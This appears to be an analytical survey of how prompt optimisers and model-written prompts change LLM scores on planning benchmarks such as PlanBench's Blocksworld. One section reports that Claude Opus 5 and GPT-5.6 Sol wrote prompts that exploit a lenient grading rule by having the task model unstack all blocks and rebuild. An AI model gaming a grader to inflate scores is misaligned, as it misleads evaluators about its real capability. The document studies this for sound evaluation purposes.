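The task model was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, set to low reasoning effort, which limits how long it reasons before answering. It attempted 600 test questions from the version of PlanBench that accepts only the shortest plans. Singhal and colleagues switched to this version after finding that some prompts had exploited an ambiguity in the other version.

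| Who or what wrote the prompt | Score | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench's official query | about 5% | one prompt |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | about 22% | mean of ten prompts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | mean of ten prompts |
| RLPE (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | 46.6% | mean of ten prompts |
| GEPA | 50.8% | one selected prompt |
| TextGrad | 51.5% | one selected prompt |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | mean of ten prompts |

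The two lowest figures are calculated from the reported gains. RLPE's prompts scored 41.4 points more than the official query, which puts the query at 5.2%. The untrained writer's prompts scored 17.1 points more than the query, or 22.3%. One of the untrained writer's ten prompts was unusable and counted as zero. The other nine averaged about 25%, so training still accounts for more than 20 points when that prompt is excluded.

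GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and both versions of Qwen each wrote ten prompts from ten different batches of traces, so their scores show how well a typical prompt did. GEPA and TextGrad instead searched with 979 training questions, compared their candidates on 601 more and submitted only the best one. If Singhal and colleagues had selected from RLPE's ten prompts in the same way, its score would probably have been higher than 46.6%. The table is therefore not good evidence that GEPA or TextGrad writes better prompts than RLPE. The 0.7-point difference between GEPA and TextGrad is also too small to rank them, since it is about four questions out of 600 and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

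GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the revisions inside GEPA and TextGrad. The prompts it wrote from ten traces without a search averaged 43.5%. With a search and far more data, its prompts scored 7 to 8 points higher than that. Prompts that Claude Opus 5 wrote from ten traces without a search scored nearly 15 points higher. On this task, which model wrote the prompt mattered more than the search. Singhal and colleagues did not run either optimiser with Claude Opus 5 as the writer, and that untested combination may score higher still.

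Dumitrescu and colleagues also found that elaborate search may be unnecessary. Their optimiser is a single agent that looks at up to 15 of the worst answers, revises the prompt, tests it and usually restores the previous version if the score drops. It matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks, using between a seventh and a half as many trial runs.

Asking a writer to improve its own prompts added little. Singhal and colleagues gave each writer its prompts back, along with new traces of the task model using them. On PlanBench, the revisions gained less than 3 points for every writer except the untrained Qwen, which started low and gained about 9. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts still scored well below Claude Opus 5's, so the small gains don't show that the prompts were close to the best possible.

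By the definition in the first section, the elicitation gap for the official query is at least 53 points over this set of prompts. It is probably larger, because 58.1% is an average and Claude Opus 5's best prompt must have scored at least that high.

### Why the baseline was so low

Gains on the study's other benchmarks were smaller. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, RLPE raised the score from about 35% to 51.6%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it raised the score from about 15% to 27.5%. RLPE was the best prompt writer on both, while Claude Opus 5, the best on PlanBench, came behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The best prompt writer on one benchmark may therefore not be the best on another.

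PlanBench's gains may be larger partly because its official query is a default from 2022, not an expert's best attempt at a prompt for gpt-oss-20b.

Singhal and colleagues also told the writers how the grader finds a plan in a reply, which the official query doesn't explain. The writers could therefore tell the task model to put one action on each line and to leave out its working, which the grader might count as part of the plan. Some of the failures under the official query may be correct plans that the grader misread, but the totals don't show how many.

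The gain is still real. An evaluator who relied on the official query would have reported 5% for a model that could solve more than half of the tasks with a different prompt and no extra tools. But the gain comes from both better planning instructions and better instructions about the answer format, and a person who had read the grader's rules could have written the format instructions in a few minutes.

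The models that wrote the prompts may also have seen Blocksworld in training, since PlanBench has been public for years. Dumitrescu and colleagues found evidence of such an effect when they removed their optimiser's tools for inspecting failures. With GPT-5 writing the prompts, the reduced optimiser stayed competitive on public benchmarks but fell well behind on specialised business tasks. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 had seen the public benchmarks in training and could write good advice from memory. Gains on Blocksworld might therefore overstate how much the same models could improve prompts for an unfamiliar planning problem.

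### Do the gains carry over to other models?

Singhal and colleagues used Enigmata, not PlanBench, to test whether a prompt writer's skill carries over to other task models. They took the writer that had trained on Enigmata with gpt-oss-20b as its task model, showed it traces from five other task models, and had it write ten new prompts for each. Because the prompts were new, the test does not measure whether a finished prompt carries over from one model to another.

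| Task model | Mean change from the baseline prompt (points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

The improvement carried over well to a larger model from the same family but hardly at all to the others. Three of the five new models scored slightly worse on average with the new prompts than with no added instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use up to 32,000 thinking tokens, so it may have needed less advice about how to reason. That can't explain the lower scores of GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma, which ran at low reasoning effort.

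For both GPT-5 nano and Gemma, the best of the model's ten prompts scored 6 to 7 points above their average. It raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points and Gemma's by 2.8. However, Singhal and colleagues identified the best prompt by its test score, which favours prompts that scored well by luck. With 565 test questions, the best of ten equally good prompts would score about 3 points above their average by chance alone. The actual gaps were larger, so the prompts did differ in quality, but Gemma's small gain might disappear on new puzzles.

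A prompt optimised for one model can also raise another model's scores. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose scores rose by an average of 9.0 points. Prompts that GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised its scores by an average of 12.2 points. This test, like the one on Enigmata, did not involve planning.

For an evaluator, the small losses are only a problem if the new prompt replaces the baseline without a comparison.

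### Results on other planning benchmarks

Tests of optimisers on other planning tasks are older and show much smaller gains. *REPROMPT* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) presents an optimiser for cases where no program can check the final answer. One language model summarises the problems that recur in a batch of the task model's attempts. To address them, another adds a step to the prompt's instructions or makes an existing one more precise, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

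Chen and colleagues tested an optimised prompt on TravelPlanner, where the model must plan a day-by-day trip that respects a budget and common sense. GPT-4 Turbo produced fully acceptable plans for 2.78% of 180 tasks with Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again. The optimised prompt raised this to 3.89%, from five plans to seven, but the 180 tasks include the ten that the optimiser had learned from. On the other 170, the score went from four plans to five, which is no evidence of an improvement.

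With the optimised prompt, the share of common-sense requirements that the plans met rose from 56% to 80%, largely because more trips followed a sensible route between cities. But a plan counts only if it meets every requirement, and the model still mixed up flight numbers. An optimiser can therefore correct a common error without changing the final score much.

PromptAgent scored 2.11% in the same test, worse than no optimisation. Chen and colleagues report that it rewrote the original prompt so heavily that the model stopped following the required format. They had to adapt PromptAgent to run it on TravelPlanner, so this was not a test of the method at its best.

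They also tested DeepSeek-R1, an early model trained to reason at length, on scheduling meetings with friends in different places. Its score rose from 21% to 26% on 100 tasks, nine of which the optimiser had trained on. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of about 6 points for the difference, so this result is also compatible with no effect.

It is hard to say why the gains were so much smaller than on PlanBench. TravelPlanner sets many more conditions at once. REPROMPT also had only ten examples, without correct answers, while GEPA and TextGrad had well over a thousand graded questions. The models and starting prompts differed as well.

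### Optimisers against skilled people

Claims that optimisers write prompts as well as people often rely on comparisons with weak human prompts. Wang and colleagues call PromptAgent's prompts "expert-level", meaning that they contain the detailed guidance and subject knowledge an expert would include. The human prompts it outperformed were ordinary. Singhal and colleagues did not ask a person to write a prompt from the same traces and grader description that their models received, so the nearest evidence on how people and optimisers compare comes from tasks other than planning.

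Giummarra and colleagues compared a prompt that a person had written according to standard practice with a one-line prompt, GEPA, and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a page of instructions placed before the question. Questions in HotpotQA, the other benchmark in the table, require combining facts from several documents. HotpotQA scores measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, and MATH-500 scores are the percentage correct.

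| Benchmark and task model | One-line prompt | Manual prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 79.7 | 82.2 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 |

GEPA beat the manual prompt by 3.6 points on MATH-500 with both models, or nine problems out of 250. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. For Qwen, GEPA found no better prompt and returned the one it had started with. SkillOpt did worse, raising Qwen's score on the selection tasks by 15.6 points but lowering its test score by 3.2. A gain on the tasks used to select a prompt is therefore poor evidence of a gain on new ones.

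The comparison also put the human prompt writer at a disadvantage, because GEPA could revise its prompt in response to failures, while the researchers used the manual prompt as first written. In a pilot, they had started both optimisers from a hand-tuned prompt, and neither optimiser improved it. They then switched to a one-line starting prompt to leave more room for change, so the gains in the table are larger than a careful prompt writer should expect.

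In two other studies, the optimiser's advantage over manual prompt-writing ranged from large to negative. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to a manual prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of software tools. The manual prompt had left little room for improvement. GEPA lengthened it from 358 tokens to 1,599 and raised accuracy on two parts of the test from 91.0% to 92.5% and from 87.6% to 90.4%.

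In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), researchers expanded a one-line prompt to about ten lines, using guidelines recorded in calibration sessions. An optimiser called MIPRO expanded the same line to about forty. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the manual prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 0.06 and the optimised prompt raised it by 0.44. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gains were 0.09 and 0.24. When that model could think before answering, the manual prompt raised the score more than the optimised one did, by 0.09 compared with 0.02.

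## What does a better prompt change?

A score can rise under a new prompt for at least four reasons: the grader can read answers it used to reject, the prompt supplies information the model lacked, the model reasons for longer or more carefully, or the model's answers now show an ability it already had. One prompt can have several of these effects, and the last two overlap because reasoning can bring out an existing ability. Evaluators still need to tell them apart, since a model that gains 20 points from a formatting instruction is no better at planning than before.

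### Answers the grader can read

*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports an extreme case. A small Qwen model had to return its answers to maths problems as JSON, a structured text format. Under the reference prompt, none of its replies was valid JSON, so it scored zero, although a more lenient program found the right answer in 47.5% of the same replies. Optimised prompts raised the official score to 34.3%. Because that is still below 47.5%, the increase is not evidence that the model became better at maths.

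Optimised prompts can also raise the score while making answers harder to read. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three optimisers on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. The starting prompt specified a reply containing only a JSON object. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning first, so many replies reached the 200-token limit before the answer. When Han and Kim reran the same prompts with a 1,024-token limit, every reply was readable.

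| Result on HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Correct answers, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |

At the higher limit, better prompts raised scores by 36 to 45 points. Almost none of that gain came from making more replies readable to the grader, which could already read almost every reply to the starting prompt. At the lower limit, unfinished replies reduced the measured gain and put MIPROv2 last instead of first.

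In chess puzzles, it is less clear what a better prompt changes. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gave each model a list of the legal moves, but some models still returned illegal ones, which the researchers attribute partly to bad formatting. The largest gain was Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's, from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. The prompts that produced it were about 78% examples and 22% chess advice, with no added formatting instructions. But a solved example also shows the model how to format its answer, so better formatting may have contributed to the gain.

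### Information the model lacked

*DetourBench* (2026) isolates the effect of a single sentence. Its agents look through linked records to answer a question, and one available action opens a "point-in-time view", which shows the rules as they stood on a given date. In half of the runs, the opening text names this action. The other half omits only that sentence, so the action is still available and its address still appears in the records. Four models attempted 40 problems three times in each version, for a total of 960 episodes.

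| Model | Used the view, with sentence | Used the view, without | Succeeded, with sentence | Succeeded, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 100% | 5% | 98% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 68% | 69% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87% | 32% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 2% | 85% | 42% |

On average, removing the sentence cut use of the view by 63 percentage points and the success rate by 41. The agents also read roughly three more irrelevant provisions per episode. Even when a model solved the same problem in both versions, it took a less direct route without the sentence.

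The view was helpful but not essential. Without the sentence, Claude almost never opened the view and still succeeded in 42% of episodes, while DeepSeek opened it in 68% and succeeded in 38%. The models could also have found the view on their own, so the experiment measures the value of pointing out available information more than that of supplying a missing fact.

A controlled comparison of this kind is hard to build. The benchmark's creators also prepared 142 pairs of problems to test two other kinds of cue, but rejected them all because the two versions in each pair differed by more than the intended change.

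In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied facts that the model would otherwise have had to work out. In one task, the model had to identify which facts could ever become true from a given starting state. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.4% without help and 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of these facts. A list of roughly half of them lowered the score to 36.9%, perhaps because the model treated it as complete. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the gain came from the list's contents rather than the prompt's length.

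PlanBench's official query already states the rules of Blocksworld, so those rules cannot explain a new prompt's gain over it. The new prompts could add a planning method or the rules the grader uses to read answers. They could also leave out information, because Singhal and colleagues deliberately let each prompt writer decide whether to include the Blocksworld rules.

### Longer or more careful reasoning

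Singhal and colleagues believe that "most of a prompt's effect is guiding reasoning", and they chose their benchmarks partly on that basis. Before training the prompt writer, they ran gpt-oss-20b at different reasoning-effort settings with the same baseline prompt. They kept the benchmarks, including PlanBench, on which more effort raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more.

This check shows that the model could solve more tasks with the same prompt if it reasoned for longer, but not that the optimised prompts worked in the same way. The researchers selected benchmarks for this property, so the result is weak evidence of how often other benchmarks have it.

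A more direct test would count the tokens the model writes under each prompt at the same effort setting. If an optimised prompt led the model to write as many tokens as it does at a higher setting, and to score the same, the prompt would mainly be increasing effort. If the model scored higher with the same number of tokens, it would be using them better.

Han and Kim found that, at the 1,024-token limit, the model reasoned before its answer in 2.7% of replies to the starting prompt and in 26% to 62% of replies to the optimised ones. Of the three optimisers, MIPROv2 produced the prompts that drew out reasoning most often, and it also had the highest score. TextGrad was last on both measures. Three optimisers are too few to establish a trend, and Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately from that of the prompts' other contents.

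Reasoning probably does not explain the whole gain. TextGrad's prompts added visible reasoning to about 23% of replies but raised the score by 36 points. Unless the extra reasoning was concentrated on the questions that counted towards this score, something else must have helped. The grader required an exact match with the reference answer, so advice on phrasing answers could have helped.

*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found that optimised prompts increased the calculation and logical reasoning in answers to maths problems, but the same prompts did not have this effect on other tasks. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared the edits that optimisers make. Edits that asked for step-by-step work or self-monitoring were associated with better scores on logical and sequential reasoning, while edits that made a prompt more complex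 were associated with worse scores on mathematics. Their analysis is observational, so other differences between the prompts may explain part of these associations.

The kind of reasoning can matter as well as the amount, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in the liquid-mixing experiment suggest.

### Ability the model already had

Huang and colleagues looked for unexpressed ability inside the models. They used ACPBench-Hard, which breaks planning into eight types of question, with 130 questions of each type. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and concluded that the results reflect two abilities:

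- **Operational reasoning** concerns single steps, such as which actions are legal now and what state an action produces.
- **Structural enumeration** concerns the whole space of possibilities, such as which facts can ever become true and which must become true in every successful plan.

Their statistical model multiplies two chances of success:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. The function σ converts the difference between each ability and the matching difficulty into a probability. The overall chance is the product of the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, a model with a 0.9 chance on the operational part of a question and a 0.2 chance on the structural part has an overall chance of 0.18.

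This model fitted the results better than a single-ability model, but it predicted only slightly more held-out answers correctly (86.1% compared with 84.7%). Larger language models and chain-of-thought were associated with higher operational ability, but with little or no improvement in structural ability. The chain-of-thought condition changed more than the prompt, because it also switched on the language models' thinking mode.

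To find out whether the models had information that their answers did not show, Huang and colleagues used a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

predict "valid" if w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c > 0

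The h's are the numbers in the hidden state. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant c on examples with known labels, then test the probe on new ones. The language model does not change. The probe can only take a weighted sum, so it has little capacity to solve a planning problem itself. A high score therefore suggests that the hidden state already separates valid answers from invalid ones.

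Huang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5 models a candidate answer and compared the probe's verdict on it with the model's own. The probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. The first row of this table follows from those two figures and the second row, which the researchers report:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output right | 34% | 16% |
| Model's output wrong | 32% | 18% |

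The researchers call the 32% "externalization failures", meaning that the model's hidden state contained the right verdict but its output did not. However, if a probe is right 66% of the time and the model is right 50% of the time, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 33% of cases even if their errors were unrelated. The 32% therefore adds little to the two accuracy figures, and it doesn't show that the hidden state contained the right verdict in those particular cases.

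### Why prompting might help only one kind of planning

The probe did best on questions about the state an action produces, where it was right 88% of the time. In 45% of those cases, the probe was right and the model's output was wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that a prompt can help here because the model already has a correct internal judgement to draw on. On two of the three structural tasks, the probe was right only about 58% of the time, and many of its errors were on questions the model also got wrong. The researchers infer that the models may largely lack the ability to do these tasks, in which case no prompt could bring it out.

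Other results in the study make the division less clear. On the third structural task, determining which facts can become true, the probe was right 71% of the time, above its overall average. Explicitly prompting for structural reasoning helped most Qwen models on structural tasks but lowered the scores of all three Gemma models. Its effect on operational tasks also varied between model families.

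Huang and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-27B analyse its failures and try again. This raised its scores by 6 and 12 points on two structural tasks, compared with 3 to 8 points on three operational tasks. Its score on the remaining structural task, which asks for an action that can never become possible, stayed below 8%. The model can therefore improve on some structural tasks without an oracle's list of facts, although a retry loop may help more than a prompt alone if it includes feedback on which attempts failed.

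A probe's failure is also weak evidence that an ability is absent, because the hidden state may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot separate. And judging a candidate answer is easier than finding one. With chain-of-thought, the models were right 63% of the time on yes-or-no questions about impossible actions, but only about 3% of the time when they had to name an impossible action.

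### Can the model use what a probe finds?

The argument for prompting assumes that the model can use the information a probe decodes. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied models trained to write plans. Probes could separate legal from illegal actions even in some models whose output probabilities separated them poorly. This is evidence that the models contain the information, but not that they use it when they plan.

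To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden state, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes. Ma and Rui (2026) did this with rhyming couplets in *Where's the Plan?*. In the largest models from three families, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the hidden state at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, so they were not relying on the information the probe had found there.

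In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They divided the hidden state into thousands of features and removed small groups of them. When they removed features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer, 13% to 27% of the true-or-false answers changed. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Probes may rely on features that matter little to the answer partly because of how researchers fit them. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target accurately along directions that failed this kind of causal test, while probes tuned to pass it were largely reliable.

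These experiments did not involve planning, but Huang and colleagues' own follow-up gives reason to doubt the probe on planning questions too. They expected the list of reachable facts to help most where both the probe and the output had been wrong, since the model seemed to lack the information. The list corrected 14.3% of those failures and 12.2% of those where only the output had been wrong, with no detectable difference between the two rates. The probe's results did not predict which failures came from missing information, so it is doubtful that they can identify the ones a better prompt could fix.

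### Which gains count as elicitation?

When a better prompt improves the model's reasoning or draws out an ability it already has, the gain is clearly elicitation, because the model still does all the planning. A gain from more readable answers also counts towards the elicitation gap as defined earlier, because the grading rule stays the same. But a better grader could produce the same gain without a new prompt, and the gain is not evidence of better planning.

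Adding information to a prompt can complete the description of the task or change the task itself. Any solver, including conventional planning software, needs the rules of Blocksworld, so stating them completes the description. Supplying a list of reachable facts changes the task, because the model was supposed to find those facts through search. The sentence in DetourBench falls between these two cases, because the action was always available but the agent had to notice it.

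An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain each of these explanations accounts for by adding the parts of a prompt separately and together. For example, a hypothetical PlanBench prompt might add one instruction to put only the final plan in the reply and another to track the blocks after each move.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% |
| Baseline with layout instruction | 20% |
| Baseline with tracking instruction | 14% |
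| Baseline with both | 50% |

The layout instruction adds 10 points by itself and 36 when the tracking instruction is already there. The tracking instruction adds 4 points by itself and 30 when the layout instruction is already there. This could be because PlanBench's grader also reads visible working, so tracking helps little unless the working is kept out of the reply. How the full gain of 40 points is divided therefore depends heavily on which instruction is added first. Averaged over the two orders, layout adds 23 points and tracking adds 17.

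Adding a third part, such as a fact about the task, requires eight prompts instead of four. The experiment also needs three controls:

- A second grader extracts the intended plan from every saved reply, without correcting it, to show how much of the gain comes from readability.
- Irrelevant text of the same length replaces the added information, to separate its content from the effect of a longer prompt.
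- The baseline runs again at a higher effort setting, chosen so that the model writes about as many tokens as it does under the new prompt.

A gain that remains after these controls could come from more careful reasoning or from an ability that the baseline prompt failed to bring out. Probes could help distinguish these explanations if the evaluator recorded the probes' results before changing the prompt. If Huang and colleagues are right, the new prompt will fix a larger share of the failures where the probe was right than of those where it was wrong. If it fixes both equally often, the probe has not identified the ability that the prompt brings out.

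## Can a better prompt make a model look more capable than it is?

A model's score can overstate its ability in three ways. The prompt may exploit the grading rule, it may contain the method the model was supposed to find, or the score may be the luckiest of many. A prompt optimiser keeps whatever raises the score, so any of these can happen without anyone intending it. Evaluators often treat a score as a lower bound on ability, assuming that a model that solved 60% of the tasks under some prompt can solve at least 60%, but any of these problems can make that assumption wrong.

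### Prompts that take advantage of the grading rule

PlanBench's plan-generation rule accepts any valid plan, however long. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both took advantage of this in the prompts they wrote for Singhal and colleagues, many of which told the task model to unstack every block onto the table and then build the goal from scratch. One included the words "extra moves cost nothing – only legality and the final goal matter." The trained RLPE writer never took this approach, and many of its prompts asked for short plans.

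The researchers also tested each writer under PlanBench's other rule, which accepts only the shortest plans. In this table, the scores for any valid plan can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Who wrote the prompts | Any valid plan | Shortest plans only | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.4% | 58.1% | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 43.5% | 23.0 |
| RLPE | 62.5% | 46.6% | 15.9 |

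GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts scored 4 points higher than RLPE's under the lenient grading rule but 3 points lower under the strict one, so which of the two looks like the better prompt writer depends on the rule used.

The drops don't measure how much the leading models' prompts had gained from extra moves, because shortest plans are also harder to find. RLPE's prompts hadn't used the trick and still lost 15.9 points. The other two writers' prompts lost 4 to 7 points more, but even this difference is only a rough guide to the gain, because each writer wrote new prompts for the strict rule.

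Grading the same plans under both rules gives a cleaner comparison. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld and one solved example, with no optimised instructions. On tasks where each starting tower held two of the blocks needed for the goal, about 58% of its plans were valid, but only 10% were as short as possible. The valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Accepting any valid plan can therefore hide a lot of inefficiency, even when the prompt doesn't encourage inefficient plans.

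It is debatable whether the prompts exploited the grader. Singhal and colleagues write that the leading models "discovered" that extra moves carry no penalty. But the researchers' instructions to every writer already stated that any valid plan counts, even if it is not the shortest. Only the task model's official query left this unclear. The two leading models used a rule they had been given, while the Qwen writers, with the same instructions, did not.

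A less drastic rule would give partial credit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues divide the length of the shortest plan by the length of the model's plan, so a valid six-step plan scores 0.67 when four steps would do. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) note that unstacking and rebuilding never takes more than twice as many steps as the shortest plan. A model that always used this method correctly would therefore score at least 0.5 under partial credit, 1 under the lenient rule, and 0 on many tasks under the strict rule.

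The grader replays every step, so the model did reach the goal legally in 78.4% of attempts with those prompts. The score can still serve as a lower bound on the model's ability to write valid plans, but not efficient ones. If a grader accepted illegal plans, a high score would not be a lower bound on either ability.

### Prompts that supply the method

The unstack-and-rebuild instruction also tells the model how to solve any Blocksworld task, so the model doesn't have to work out a method. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps by giving OpenAI's o1-mini 50 tasks with five or six blocks, whose shortest plans had 16 to 18 actions. Some prompts included a page of strategy covering the domain, its main constraints, general instructions and likely mistakes. The researchers wrote one strategy, based on unstacking and rebuilding, and the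 stronger model o1 wrote three others.

| Model | Strategy in the prompt | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | none | 30% |
| o1-mini | written by o1 (three versions) | 32%, 50% and 56% |
| o1-mini | written by the researchers | 98% |
| o1 | none | 88% |

The weaker model solved more tasks with the researchers' strategy than the stronger model did without one. Whether o1-mini plans very well in Blocksworld depends on what counts as planning, but someone who saw only the 98% score might conclude that it does.

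One view is that following a supplied method is a real and usable ability. The model still has to apply general advice to a new arrangement, keep track of the blocks and write at least 16 legal actions in the right order. Similarly, a person who learned long division from a teacher can still divide. If a user can paste the same page of advice into a prompt, the model's performance with that advice is what matters in practice, especially in safety testing, where the user may be an expert who wants help with the laborious part of a task.

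In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) make the stronger claim that a suitable prompt can activate planning ability a model already has. Their prompts include examples of a search that tries different moves, abandons dead ends and eventually reaches the goal. In an earlier version of the method, people chose the moves to suggest good intuition. Sel and colleagues replaced these with random moves from failed attempts and kept only the final steps to the solution. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the success rate was 71% with the human-guided examples and 70% with the random ones. On crosswords, the rates were 52% and 54% respectively.

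If random examples work as well as expert ones, the expert's hints were probably not doing the planning for the model. However, the random examples still showed the model how to search, when to go back and where to stop. They gave it a general method, though not a procedure for one kind of puzzle.

The opposing view is that o1-mini was executing a plan that somebody else had made. The researchers had already solved the general problem of getting from any arrangement of blocks to any other, and o1-mini only had to fill in the names of the blocks. Sel and colleagues' own definitions support this view, because they distinguish planning problems, which require looking ahead and revising, from problems that a predetermined set of steps can solve. By that definition, Blocksworld stops being a planning problem once the prompt contains the unstack-and-rebuild method and the grader accepts any valid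 plan.

Two details of Borro and colleagues' results also fit this view. With the researchers' strategy, o1-mini used on average over 4,000 fewer reasoning tokens per task, as expected if the strategy replaced a search the model would otherwise do itself. The result also depended heavily on who wrote the strategy, since one of the versions o1 wrote hardly helped. Borro and colleagues attribute the difference to human knowledge of the domain.

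Carrying out a solution can be difficult even when a model doesn't have to devise it, though. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of models trained to reason at length, reports tests in which the prompt contained a complete algorithm for either Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, or a puzzle called Checker Jumping. The algorithm brought no improvement, and the models began to fail at about the same puzzle size as before. This may partly reflect the length of the answers. Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs, and a model can make a mistake in a list that long even when it has the right algorithm.

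A high score with a supplied method is evidence that the model can execute the method accurately, which some models may not be able to do. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do when someone provides the method, but not on what it can do in an unfamiliar domain where nobody has written one down. An evaluator interested in both should report scores with and without the method. The shortest-plan rule also helps, because unstacking everything often wastes moves, so the model has to work out which blocks can stay where they are.

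### Does a supplied method work beyond the examples?

A model that has learned a method from a prompt should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same kind. Stechly and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a simple version of Blocksworld, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others one by one. The examples in the prompts showed two or three blocks, and the tests used stacks of 3 to 20.

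The researchers compared prompts whose worked reasoning ranged from very general to very specific. One example annotated each action with the states before and after it, which would suit any planning domain. Another demonstrated unstacking and rebuilding, which suits any Blocksworld task. The most specific prompt in the table showed only how to build a stack from blocks on the table. These are the scores on 261 tasks:

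| Reasoning in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| State before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Unstack and rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Build a stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With every prompt Stechly and colleagues used, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. They conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned a general procedure. They also argue that only the most specific prompt keeps anything close to the full improvement, but their figures don't fully support this. For GPT-4, the unstack-and-rebuild prompt came within 8 points of the most specific one, a difference of less than two standard errors. For Claude 3 Opus, it scored nearly 13 points higher than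 the most specific one.

Falling accuracy on taller stacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because longer plans give a model more chances to make a mistake. A stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) actions. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly but gets each action right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It would build a stack of three blocks correctly 92% of the time (0.98⁴) and a stack of 20 only 46% of the time (0.98³⁸).

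Stechly and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested it with arithmetic. Five models correctly answered all 118 single-digit sums, differences, products and quotients whose result was also a single digit. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions made up of such steps, even with worked examples in the prompt. The researchers infer that the model had not learned the procedure, since it could carry out each step. But simplifying a long expression also requires finding the right pair of brackets and copying everything else correctly, which the single-step test did not cover.

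Performance did generalise on another of the paper's tasks, in which the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. GPT-4 Turbo made no errors on problems with up to four steps and stayed above 90% accuracy until about 30 steps. Worked reasoning can therefore carry over to longer problems when each step is simple enough.

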